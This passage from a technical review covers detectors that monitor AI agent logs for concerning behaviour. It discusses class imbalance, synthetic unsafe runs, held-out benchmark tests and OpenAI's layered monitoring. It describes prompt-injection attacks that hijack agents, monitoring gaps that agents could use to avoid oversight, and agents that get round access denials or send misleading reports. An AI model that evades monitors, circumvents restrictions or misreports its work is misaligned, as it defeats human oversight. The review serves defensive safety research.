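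The correction assumes that safe and unsafe runs in training each resemble their counterparts in real traffic. Abbasi and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate precision at other base rates. Adding extra hard negatives or invented unsafe runs to the training data breaks this assumption. The correction also requires scores that are sensible probabilities. In *Too Sure to Be Safe*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) found that a detector of faults in computer system logs had an average confidence of 0.996 in its wrong answers. Class weights reduced this to 0.718, while resampling made little difference. When a model is almost certain of its mistakes, the difference between a score of 0.99 and one of 0.9999 isn't useful.

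The correction doesn't change the order of the runs, so it leaves AUROC and AUPRC unchanged and has the same effect as moving the threshold. This makes many comparisons of training methods hard to interpret. Suppose a model trained on data with 1% unsafe runs gives a run a 5% chance of being unsafe. If balancing the training data changed only the base rate, the new model would give the same run a score of 84%. With a threshold of 50%, only the new model flags the run. Recall rises and the new method seems better, although lowering the old model's threshold to about 1% would have produced the same alarms.

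A new method can change recall by ranking runs better or only by moving the threshold. To tell which, researchers can compare AUPRC, or set each model's threshold to give the same false positive rate on separate runs. If the difference in recall disappears, the new method only moved the threshold.

### The few comparisons that exist

*OpenClawBench* (2026) appears to be the only published comparison of class balances on logs from real agents. It covers anomalies in how agents work, a broader category than concerning behaviour. The original training set had about six normal runs for every anomalous one. Discarding normal runs until there were two for every anomalous one raised F1 from 0.707 to 0.714, and average F1 over the finer categories from 0.365 to 0.400. The share of runs that the model flagged also rose, from 12.4% to 17.4%, so part of this small gain may come from a lower threshold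 for flagging runs.

Describing the task better may help more. *OpenClawBench* gave general language models a guide to the task and tested them on a separate set of 300 runs, 25 of which were anomalous. With the guide, one model, MiniMax-M3, improved its F1 from 0.30 to 0.70 and its precision from 19% to 54%.

*StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard that judges single steps, and varies the ratio of safe to unsafe training samples. Weighting each class by its count made training less sensitive to that ratio, but the paper did not compare this method with others. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) uses sequences of shell commands in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples are safe. It studies methods that learn without labels, so class weights do not apply. Even when 99% of its examples are safe, the 1% that are malicious is 100 times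 the base rate assumed here.

Results from neighbouring fields do not agree on a best method. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, fine-tuned five classifiers on chat responses, 3.7% of them harmful, and tried six ways of handling the imbalance. They chose oversampling for two classifiers, and class weights, focal loss and ordinary training for one each. For each classifier, they picked the method with the highest recall and used F1 to settle near-ties. This rule may favour methods that flag more responses. The validation set contained only about 190 harmful examples, so a two-point difference in recall was about four examples.

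On system logs, *LogLLM* (2024) found that oversampling detected faults better than class weights did. *Data Optimization in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites studies that recommend trying undersampling first. Keeping the natural class balance can also work best. *TWGuard* (2026), a text filter for Taiwan, had higher precision and slightly lower recall when trained on data with the natural rate of unsafe text (7.2%) than when trained on balanced data. Its precision was higher at most levels of recall, so in this case the ranking itself improved.

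Because there is so little evidence, a developer has good reason to start with ordinary training and a carefully chosen threshold, and to keep a more complicated method only if it improves AUPRC on their own logs.

### Manufacturing unsafe runs

No reweighting can add kinds of misbehaviour that the training set lacks, so developers often make their own unsafe examples. *TrajAD* uses a procedure called Perturb-and-Complete, which alters a good run and lets it continue:

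1. Take a run that completed its task correctly and choose a step, usually near the middle.
2. Change that step. The new version might contain flawed reasoning, a call to the wrong tool or a pointless loop.
3. Have a language model write the remaining steps so that they follow from the change.
4. Label the run anomalous and record the altered step as the place where it went wrong.

For the portal log, the procedure could start from a run in which the agent stops after the second refusal and reports this honestly. It would then insert a successful attempt by another route and have the language model write the misleading final report.

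*TrajAD* produced 31,742 anomalous runs from 34,436 good ones and paired each with its original, so that both classes cover the same tasks. In a check of 500 samples, people agreed with the labelled type of anomaly 96% of the time and with its labelled position 94.5% of the time. But most of these anomalies are ordinary mistakes and wasted effort, which makes them less useful for training a detector of unauthorised actions. The detector's macro-F1 peaked at 85% with 50,000 training samples and fell to 82% with the full set.

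HINTBench also starts from safe runs, which a language model wrote for 30 hand-made settings such as banking and travel booking. Wang and colleagues then injected risks at one to three points in each run by changing an action, a tool call, a record of progress or a report to the user. This produced runs in which an early fault leads to later ones.

In both procedures, a model simulates what an agent would do. Red-team exercises instead record what a working agent does when people deliberately attack or tempt it. AgentDojo automates such attacks by planting instructions in the output of tools. From its published runs of five models, Abbasi and colleagues took 2,294 in which the attack succeeded and 4,987 in which it failed, so about two-thirds of these attempts produced no positive example. One version of GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the successes, so a detector trained on them might learn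 how that model writes as well as how a hijacked agent behaves. Such attacks also yield few examples of agents that exceed their authority without any attacker, as in the Medicare case.

### Learning the generator instead of the behaviour

A synthetic example can differ from a real one in ways unrelated to safety. If a different model wrote the end of every anomalous run, a classifier can score well by detecting the change of model. *TrajAD* found a related problem in early tests, which was that models often picked out the right step without identifying what was wrong with it. Its final measure therefore also requires a matching description of the error, and the trained detector scored 54% on it.

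AgentDrift is a clearer case, because its generator apparently used a different template for each category of run. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in its logs, without using the meaning of the agent's actions, and got an AUROC of 0.999. The classifier's strongest sign of a safe run was the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless runs in the training data and 85% of the failed attacks, but in only 5% of the successful attacks.

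Removing the digits changed AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other phrases also revealed the category. AgentDrift came with a check that it could not be solved using surface features, but the check evidently covered too few of them. The result also casts doubt on DriftNet's recall of about 98.5% on the same runs, since a detector could reach that figure by recognising templates.

AgentDojo's runs come from real agents, but its attacks reuse a few fixed phrases. Abbasi and colleagues found that five phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and none of the harmless runs. They also appeared in 95% of the failed attacks, so a classifier that relies on them detects attacks but barely distinguishes the runs where the agent obeyed from those where it didn't.

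A text detector's performance can also depend on which language model simulates the user. Naagarajan and Streif scored runs by how far their text was from the text of successful runs. When they replaced the model that simulated the customer, this detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the AUROC of a detector that used the agent's activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

Developers can test for such traces by training a simple word-count classifier on their own data. If the classifier does nearly as well as the real detector, the benchmark can't show that the detector has learnt anything about behaviour. When a model has altered runs to make them concerning, developers can have the same model rewrite the endings of the safe runs, so that both classes contain text from the same mix of sources. Abbasi and colleagues recommend building hard negatives from the same templates as attacks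 and varying the wording of attacks.

### Screening in stages

No detector in the table of precision figures comes close to a false positive rate of 0.0095%, but several used in sequence might. An operator could run rules that need little compute on every log, pass the flagged runs to a small classifier, and send those still flagged to a language model judge. In this invented example, each detector's false positive rate is the one it would have on all harmless runs.

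| Stage | Recall | False positive rate | Concerning runs left | Harmless runs left, independent errors | Harmless runs left, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | – | – | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Rules | 95% | 10% | 950 | 999,900 | 999,900 |
| Small classifier | 90% | 5% | 855 | 49,995 | 499,950 |
| Judge | 90% | 2% | 770 | 1,000 | 199,980 |

The recalls multiply, so the overall recall is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77. Each stage looks good by itself, but together they lose almost a quarter of the concerning runs. To keep 90% overall, each of the three would need a recall of about 96.5%. The rules need particular care because later stages can't recover the runs they discard.

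The drop in false alarms is much harder to predict. If the detectors make independent errors, about 1,000 harmless runs remain and 43% of the final alarms are correct. If the other two detectors also flag every harmless run that the judge wrongly flags, 199,980 remain and fewer than one alarm in 250 is correct. In that case, the extra stages save computing time but don't reduce the false positive rate below the judge's own.

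Real detectors probably fall in between. In the tests on AgentDrift, three of the trained detectors flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary harmless runs, so they shared at least some errors. Abbasi and colleagues ran one published monitor on two different language models and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 between the two versions' flags. Some of that agreement is on genuine attacks, so it doesn't show how many false alarms they shared. An operator can measure shared false alarms directly by running every stage on the same few thousand harmless logs.

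Using different evidence at each stage should make the errors more independent. For example, the rules might use error codes, the classifier a model's activations and the judge the agent's claims. However, the misses also become more independent, which can lower the combined recall. If the recalls in the table came from separate tests on all concerning runs, the combined recall could be as high as 90% if the misses coincided, or as low as 75% if no run was missed by more than one stage.

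### How many cases could still be missed

Reviewing a random sample of the runs that screening discarded can also give an upper limit on how many of them were concerning. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends that experts regularly inspect a sample of runs. But when concerning runs are very rare, a sample that contains none gives a useful limit only if it is very large.

Suppose an operator has 10 million runs that raised no alarm. Reviewers read a random 500,000 of them (5%) and find no concerning runs. If M of the 10 million were concerning, each would have a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all of them were left out would be about 0.95^M. For M = 60 this is 4.6%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that there are no more than about 60 concerning runs among the 10 million, but can't rule out 50 at that confidence level.

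The rule of three is a quick version of this calculation. If n randomly sampled runs contain no cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n.

| Runs reviewed, none concerning | Upper limit on the rate | Possible missed cases in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 600 |
| 500,000 | 0.0006% | 60 |

Whether a limit of 60 missed cases is low depends on how many cases the alarms found. Recall is at least 94% if they led to 1,000 confirmed cases, but could be as low as 25% if they led to only 20. A single concerning run in the sample would raise the limit to about 95.

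The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every concerning run they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to 75, and if they recognise half, it rises to 120. At one minute per run, reading 500,000 logs would take more than 8,000 hours, so an operator would almost certainly give most of the work to a language model. The limit then depends on the model's recall for the runs that the detectors missed. If the model misses the same kinds of run as the detectors, it could read all 10 million runs and find nothing, and the number of missed cases would be as uncertain as before.

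## Whether detectors work on tasks, tools and agents they were not trained on

Most scores in the earlier sections come from test runs that resemble the training runs, often with the same tools, generator and labelling rules. An operator's agents will use tools that no benchmark contains, such as the portal in the Medicare case. Held-out tests, in which researchers leave a whole domain, dataset or agent out of training, give a better estimate of how a detector will perform on such agents. Scores in these tests fall by between two and almost forty points, depending on how much changes at once.

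### A new website or service

The easiest tests hold out part of a dataset, so the test data were built by the same people in the same way as the training data. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called PolicyGuard-4B to decide whether a web agent broke a written policy, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. Their data cover five domains: a forum, a map service, a code-hosting site, an online shop and a shop's administration pages. The guard's accuracy was 90.8% on domains left out of training and about 93% on domains used in training.

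A loss of two to three points is small, but much of the setup stayed the same. All 733 underlying runs came from one agent, GPT-4o drafted the policies, another language model assigned most of the labels, and every run has the same text format. The guard also receives the policy, so it doesn't need prior training on what counts as a violation on the new site. General models with about 70 billion parameters reached over 88% with no training on the benchmark. The result therefore mainly shows that a small guard can learn to compare actions with a written rule and still do so on an unfamiliar website.

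*SAFETY SENTRY* holds out a service instead of a website. Its guard sorts proposed actions into execute, ask or refuse. The researchers collected actions on nine self-hosted services, including health records, a password manager and team chat, and kept the mail service out of training. The guard reached 85% accuracy on the mail service. The best general models reached 70% to 73% on the main test set, where always giving the most common answer would score 38%. Although the mail service was new to the guard, the same list of fourteen triggers determined the labels on every service. Email also probably has a lot in common with chat and file sharing, which were in the training data.

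*TrajAD* held out embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world, from its detector's training. On these tasks, the detector still beat the same model without that training, but this baseline is easy to beat because general models did badly on the anomalies in every domain. The same Perturb-and-Complete procedure produced the anomalies in all domains, so a detector that had learnt to recognise the procedure's output would do well on embodied tasks too.

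These results are encouraging for an operator who adds one new tool to a system and changes nothing else. They are much weaker evidence that a guard bought from a vendor and trained on other people's runs will work on the operator's own system.

### A whole benchmark left out

Jiao and Anderson tested TACIT, their classifier on a language model's activations, under conditions closer to that situation. They trained it on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each of the six in turn. The table shows macro-F1 for the multi-layer version with Qwen3-4B. The last column shows the score for a detector that flags runs by tossing a coin, calculated from each benchmark's share of unsafe runs.

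| Benchmark | TACIT, benchmark in training | TACIT, benchmark left out | AgentDoG as released | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 50.0 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 50.0 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 | 61.1 | 49.0 |

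TACIT's average falls by 20.5 points, and its lead over AgentDoG, the strongest guard in the comparison, shrinks from 23.9 points to 4.6. The first column covers only a fifth of each benchmark and the second covers all of it, but this explains little of the fall, because AgentDoG was the same in both tests and its average only moved from 62.3 to 61.1.

The overall average also combines an average drop of 6.6 points on R-Judge and ASSEBench with one of 27.5 points on the other four benchmarks. On those four, TACIT averaged 55.1 and AgentDoG 48.9, compared with 48.4 for a coin toss. TACIT scored slightly below a coin toss on TraceSafe.

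TACIT's remaining lead over AgentDoG is also uncertain. Much of it depends on TACIT's score of 84.3 on ASSEBench, which looks like an outlier, since the other five versions of TACIT scored between 71.7 and 74.0 there. One of those versions, the simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 58.3 over all six benchmarks, below AgentDoG. Jiao and Anderson give a margin of error of one point either way for TACIT's average, but this covers only random variation in which runs each benchmark contains. An operator also needs to know how TACIT would do on a benchmark outside these six. If we treat the six as a random sample of possible benchmarks, the 95% interval for TACIT's lead runs from about −2 to 11 points.

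Other detectors have failed more completely. In *DRAFT*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on AuraGen, a set of synthetic runs, and tested them on ASSEBench. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave nearly the same verdict on every ASSEBench run, although a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B reached 90.5% accuracy on AuraGen's own test runs. Ordinary fine-tuning also performed substantially worse when the model was trained on ASSEBench and tested on AuraGen.

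PolicyGuard-4B did well on new websites but badly on a different benchmark. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured the guard's F1 for the unsafe class at 87.6 on the guard's own benchmark and 7.1 on ATBench. About half of ATBench's runs are unsafe, so the lower score means the guard missed at least 92% of them. It had learnt to check runs against a specific policy, whereas ATBench tests whether a guard can tell if a run is unsafe in general.

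### Are R-Judge and ASSEBench near twins?

One explanation for the two exceptions in TACIT's results is that each of these benchmarks closely resembles one of the other five. Wang and colleagues describe the runs and risks in R-Judge and ASSEBench as "highly similar", and found that models trained on ASSEBench did well on R-Judge even with ordinary fine-tuning. In both benchmarks, language models wrote the runs and people labelled them. When Jiao and Anderson left out R-Judge, TACIT could still learn from all 2,293 ASSEBench runs, so this was a weaker test of performance on unfamiliar data than it appears.

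Jiao and Anderson mention that some runs appear in more than one benchmark, but don't say which benchmarks. In their pooled experiment, they kept all copies of a run on the same side of the split. For the hold-out, they describe training on all the runs of the other five benchmarks and mention no step to remove copies, so the held-out benchmark may share runs with the training data.

However, R-Judge and ASSEBench may be easier than the other benchmarks. AgentDoG scored 91.7 and 79.4 on them and at most 61.3 on any other, although Jiao and Anderson did not train it on R-Judge or ASSEBench. Its training data might still resemble them. LlamaGuard3-8B also had its two best scores on them (64.8 and 61.7), and its training data is less likely to resemble them because it is a guard for chat messages. Similarity and ease could both contribute to the high scores.

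Leaving both R-Judge and ASSEBench out of training would help to separate the two explanations. If TACIT's score on R-Judge stayed near 89, that would mean R-Judge is easy, while a fall into the 50s would mean TACIT had been relying on ASSEBench. The experiment needs one more round of training, which takes less than an hour for either the simple probe or the multi-layer version. The result could change the overall conclusion. If the scores on both benchmarks fell to 55, TACIT's average would drop from 65.7 to about 55, well below AgentDoG's.

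### A new agent

A detector may also have to work on logs from an agent it was not trained on, for instance when an operator switches to a new model. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested a change of agent separately from a change of task. Its detector, Precog-RM, predicts whether an agent will complete its task rather than whether it will behave safely, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting concerning behaviour.

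Precog-RM starts by converting every action and every response from the environment into a vector, using an existing text encoder. A small trained network then condenses the whole run into 128 numbers. For each new task, the detector receives a few labelled runs. It averages the successful ones into one reference point and the failed ones into another. If a new run lies at distance d from the failure point and distance e from the success point, then

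P(failure) = exp(−d) / (exp(−d) + exp(−e)).

A run at distance 1 from the failure point and 2 from the success point has a 73% chance of failing.

The researchers collected runs from three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini) on the same tasks. They trained the network on runs from one, two or all three models, and always tested it on new tasks. The averages below are calculated from their results for each combination.

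| Models in training | AUROC on those models | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.858 | 0.795 |
| Two | 0.867 | 0.835 |
| Three | 0.865 | – |

AUROC fell by about six points on an unseen model when the network was trained on runs from one model, but by only about three when it was trained on runs from two. Gill and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the variety of models, because the tasks stayed the same. But adding a second model also roughly doubles the number of runs, which might have helped by itself. A fair test would compare, say, 1,000 runs from one model with 500 from each of two.

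It probably also helped that Precog-RM reads only actions and responses, so it can't depend on how a particular model phrases its reasoning. A detector that relies heavily on the agent's commentary might do worse when the agent's model changes.

For this detector, at least, a new domain is a much bigger problem than a new agent. The three benchmarks cover customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. When the researchers left a benchmark out of training, AUROC on it fell to the level of an untrained version of the network or lower, however much other data they used. The detector still received labelled runs of each new task, but the network's training on the other benchmarks did not help it to use them.

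Precog-RM's AUROC figures would not hold for detecting concerning behaviour. In most of the tests, Precog-RM received four successes and four failures of the same task, and Gill and colleagues excluded tasks that an agent always passed or always failed. An operator will rarely have four confirmed breaches from one task, and on most tasks the agent will never have committed any.

### Five possible causes

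A held-out benchmark usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. It may have new tools, a different generator, another definition of "unsafe" and a different base rate, and the detector's old threshold may no longer fit. If the detector performs worse on the benchmark, the remedy depends on which of these caused the drop.

New tools alone probably do not explain a drop of 30 points, because PolicyGuard-4B and Safety Sentry both did reasonably well on unfamiliar interfaces. However, those interfaces (new websites and a mail service) may have been closer to the training data than a new benchmark would be.

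A change of generator better explains the ATBench result. Detectors can learn traces of the process that produced a set of runs, as the section on rare cases described. With ATBench in its training data, TACIT reached a macro-F1 of 94.5 on it, while GPT-5.4 as a judge classified 73.7% of the runs correctly. The two metrics are roughly comparable here because ATBench is balanced. A classifier on a 4-billion-parameter model seems unlikely to be 20 points better than GPT-5.4 at recognising danger. More probably, it learnt something about how ATBench's creators generate or label runs, and that knowledge was useless once ATBench was left out of training.

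For TraceSafe, the definition of "unsafe" probably matters most. Of its 1,080 unsafe runs, 630 belong to categories in which the agent's action doesn't properly match the tool's interface, for example because a parameter has lost its description or the agent has invented a value. The only other examples in Jiao and Anderson's breakdown of risks by benchmark are 74 labels in ATBench. Leaving TraceSafe out of training therefore removes nearly all examples of its main type of unsafe run. An operator might not consider a missing description a breach, in which case TACIT's low score would partly reflect a disagreement about what to detect.

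Macro-F1 can change with the base rate of unsafe runs even if the detector's error rates don't. A detector with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate would have a macro-F1 of 80 when half the runs are unsafe, but 73 on AgentDojo, where 18% are. This affects comparisons between benchmarks, but it can't explain TACIT's drops, because each benchmark has nearly the same share of unsafe runs in both tests.

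A detector that ranks runs fairly well can still classify them badly if its threshold doesn't fit the data. At its released setting, Qwen3Guard-4B caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe runs in TraceSafe. When Jiao and Anderson chose a new threshold using labelled TraceSafe runs, its macro-F1 rose from 34.7 to 64.9. Its average over the six benchmarks rose from 38.4 to 54.4. AgentDoG gained only about three points from the same kind of threshold change, while DreamGuard's thresholds fitted other datasets badly.

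Jiao and Anderson do not report TACIT's held-out scores with a new threshold, which might recover some of the missing 20 points without retraining. This might also help its competitor, AgentDoG, which averaged 65.5 with adjusted thresholds, about the same as held-out TACIT. That comparison favours AgentDoG, because the adjustment used labels from the benchmarks being tested.

### Experiments that could separate them

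To identify a cause, researchers need to change one thing while keeping the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The tools and services | The agent, the generator and the labelling rules |
| Different generator | The model or procedure that produces the runs | The tasks, the tools and the labelling rules |
| Different definition | The labels, using the training set's rules | The runs and the detector's scores |
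| Different base rate | The weight of safe and unsafe runs in the score | The runs, labels and threshold |
| Poor threshold | The threshold | The model, runs and labels |

The last two experiments need no new runs or training. AUROC is a convenient first check because neither change affects it. If TACIT's AUROC on ATBench were 0.9 in the held-out test, its ranking would still be good and the problem would be the threshold. If it were 0.6, the ranking itself would be poor, and no choice of threshold could fix that.

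The definition of concerning behaviour is the next easiest to test. Reviewers could relabel 200 of the held-out runs using the rules behind the training data, then compare the detector's accuracy under both sets of labels. With 200 runs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test would detect a large effect but not a small one. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80% under the training rules, that would mean the detector had mostly applied the definition it was trained on.

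To test the generator's effect, researchers would have to produce new runs of the same tasks in a different way. Precog-RM's tests on unseen models partly do this, since they kept the tasks and changed the agent. Naagarajan and Streif's change of simulated customer, described earlier, is also a partial example. For a full test of safety detectors, researchers would take a benchmark such as ATBench, have a different model write runs for the same scenarios, and apply the same labelling rules.

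The effects may not simply add together. For instance, a new generator can raise all the scores, which also makes the old threshold too low. Researchers should therefore reset the threshold before attributing the remaining drop to anything else.

It may be more useful for an operator to know how many labelled runs from its own deployment would restore the detector's performance. Researchers could estimate this by adding 10, 50 and then 200 labelled runs from the held-out benchmark to the training data and measuring the score each time. The work required depends greatly on whether the detector needs safe or unsafe examples. An operator can set a new threshold from about 100 safe runs, as described earlier, but if one run in 10,000 is unsafe, finding 50 unsafe runs by random review would mean reading about 500,000 logs.

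### Methods meant to transfer better

Pham and colleagues try to make a guard indifferent to the format of its input. They took 1,000 safety cases from public chat datasets and had a language model rewrite them in other forms, such as a conversation, an agent run or an exchange between several agents. They then fine-tuned a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, called UniGuard, on all the versions. Besides learning to classify each version, the guard learns to give versions of the same case similar internal representations. For a version i and a matching version p, the extra loss is

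loss = −log [ exp(s(i, p)/τ) / sum over a of exp(s(i, a)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity between two representations, the sum covers p and the other versions in the comparison, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are two unrelated versions, each with a similarity of 0.7 to i. If the matching version also has a similarity of 0.7, the loss is 1.10. If its similarity rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.24. Training therefore pushes a request to leak data and an agent run that leaks the same data towards the same representation.

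On three benchmarks with formats or policies absent from its training data, UniGuard's F1 was on average 45 points higher than that of the guard it started from. Without the extra loss, its F1 was 20.5 points lower. But F1 for the unsafe class can be misleading here, because a guard can score respectably by flagging everything. The first row below is calculated from the share of unsafe runs or violations in each benchmark.

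| Guard | F1 on ATBench | F1 on PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every run | 66.4 | 59.6 |
| UniGuard's starting point | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| AgentDoG | 71.1 | 60.6 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 |

UniGuard's F1 score on ATBench is the same as that of a guard that flags every run. The original guard flagged very few runs, so flagging more would have produced the whole improvement. UniGuard may still distinguish safe from unsafe runs on ATBench, but its F1 score isn't evidence that it does. On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard scores about five points above a guard that flags every run, so it evidently learnt something. AgentDoG scores only one point above that baseline on PolicyGuardBench.

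Pham and colleagues also trained UniGuard to be less confident when it was likely to be wrong. They measured this with expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts. The average error fell from 43 points to 8. This would help an operator who sends only uncertain cases to a reviewer. But calibration error, like F1, can look good even when a guard doesn't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. A guard that flagged every ATBench run with 50% confidence would have an F1 of 66.4 and a calibration error close to zero. Accuracy or AUROC would show whether UniGuard does better than such a guard.

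Like the TRACE guard described earlier, DRAFT condenses a run into a short series of vectors before classifying it. Wang and colleagues report that DRAFT averaged 91.2% accuracy across three benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

The models were tested on the same benchmarks they were trained on, so that improvement is not evidence of transfer. Full fine-tuning was also a much stronger baseline. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 80.2% on ASSEBench and 90.5% on AuraGen, while DRAFT reached 91.6% and 92.1%. With Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning outperformed DRAFT on R-Judge, reaching 90.8% compared with 80.5%.

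When trained on either AuraGen or ASSEBench and tested on the other, DRAFT did better than full fine-tuning in both directions. Its advantage was clearest in the case where fine-tuning's performance collapsed. Wang and colleagues conclude that DRAFT relies less on the surface features of one dataset, but they warn that its performance may fall when a new domain has unfamiliar risks or different labelling rules. Each run takes 18% longer than with full fine-tuning and needs about twice as much memory (31.9 GB compared with 15.4 GB).

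More varied training data might help as much as a new architecture. Precog-RM did better on unseen agents when it was trained on more agents. Jiao and Anderson recommend a dataset that covers both harmful content and unsafe tool use with consistent labels, because TACIT's internal directions for the two were almost unrelated. Such a dataset would also make held-out tests easier to interpret, since a drop in performance could no longer come from different labelling rules.

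### From generated runs to real tools

None of these experiments trains a detector only on generated runs and then tests it on logs from agents in everyday use. UniGuard's training data are entirely synthetic, and Pham and colleagues list real deployment traces as future work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out details such as login procedures, rate limits, several users working together and complicated permissions. These details matter for breaches like the one in the portal example, where the agent's permissions determine whether step 7 is acceptable.

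Safety Sentry's setup was partly realistic. Its agents acted on working copies of real software, but language models wrote many of the tasks, and the researchers filled the services with invented content.

OpenAgentSafety is the closest held-out test. Its runs come from five agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, that worked with real tools, and a run counts as unsafe if a check recorded the unsafe action. TACIT scored 57.3 when this benchmark was left out of training. When it was included, TACIT scored 72.7, which was still its lowest result on the six benchmarks. The held-out version of TACIT was trained on data that included AgentDojo, whose runs also come from working agents, so this was not a pure test of moving from generated runs to real ones.

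A detector with a macro-F1 of 57.3 would be of little use in practice. If TACIT were equally accurate on safe and unsafe runs, it would flag about 58% of unsafe runs and about 42% of safe ones at that score. If 2% of runs were unsafe, only one in 36 flagged runs would be unsafe, compared with one in 50 runs picked at random.

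## Detectors running on real agent traffic

Several companies run detectors on agents that do real work, and some have published results. Almost all of these results are self-reported, and most are counts of alarms. None includes recall on ordinary traffic, because nobody knows which of the millions of routine runs contained concerning behaviour.

### Five months of coding runs at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described a detector for its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a category and a severity. According to company figures in IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the detector read tens of millions of runs over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as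 coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, and each run is one conversation, the detector raised a moderate alert in at most one run in 20,000. Its false positive rate for such alerts was therefore at most about 0.005%, roughly half the limit calculated earlier for a base rate of one in 10,000. But any detector can reach a low false positive rate by flagging very little, so this figure isn't enough to judge the detector without its recall.

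The announcement's closest measure of recall is that the detector had flagged every case that employees reported separately. But employees can report only what they notice, and conspicuous cases are probably easier for the detector to catch too. Suppose agents committed 100 breaches, employees noticed and reported 20, and the detector caught those 20 and 30 of the other 80. It would have flagged 100% of the cases employees reported, but its recall would be 50%.

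If employees and the detector noticed breaches independently, the share of employee reports that the detector also flagged would be a fair estimate of recall. Even then, the estimate would be imprecise if there were few reports. If a detector flags all n independent cases, the lowest recall consistent with this at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases, all flagged | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|
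| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the detector misses in open-ended traffic. The detector scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that this test is easier than real deployment in several respects.

The alerts were still useful. In one case, an agent was denied access, tried to get round the restriction and eventually switched to an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

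Some agent traffic also goes unmonitored. In March, OpenAI put the share at less than 0.1%, mostly from unusual or local setups. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later stress-tested the system as it stood in July and found gaps that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of them. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the two organisations estimated that the system was set up to monitor only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. The OpenAI figure and this estimate cover different sets of traffic, so both could be right. But if 6% of runs go unmonitored, even a perfect detector leaves the true share of concerning runs uncertain by six percentage points, as it would if those runs were unlogged.

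### Four layers and a random 5%

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which describes a much larger system. It has four layers, and each uses more computing power on fewer cases than the one before. The table is based on accounts of the report in NDTV Profit and Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site.

| Layer | Detector | What it examines | What happens next |
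|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activations | Flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest go to layer 1 |
| 1 | A language model as reviewer | The recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of the task | Sensitive workloads go to layer 3; for others, it can alert staff directly |
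| 3 | Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | It decides whether to alert staff |

OpenAI screens in stages, starting with probes, the fastest detector. It sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts that they raise many false alarms.

OpenAI reviews a random 5% of unflagged activity because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Each miss found in the sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic, so the company can estimate how much the probes miss. The review itself catches only a small share of those misses, since the other 95% of unflagged activity goes no further. The estimate depends on the layer 1 reviewer recognising what the probes missed.

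Traffic from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. So does traffic from reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the company's most advanced models. A weak probe therefore can't keep any of these cases from the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, so it can read the older steps before a summary replaces them. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, whereas the March system ran only after the session ended.

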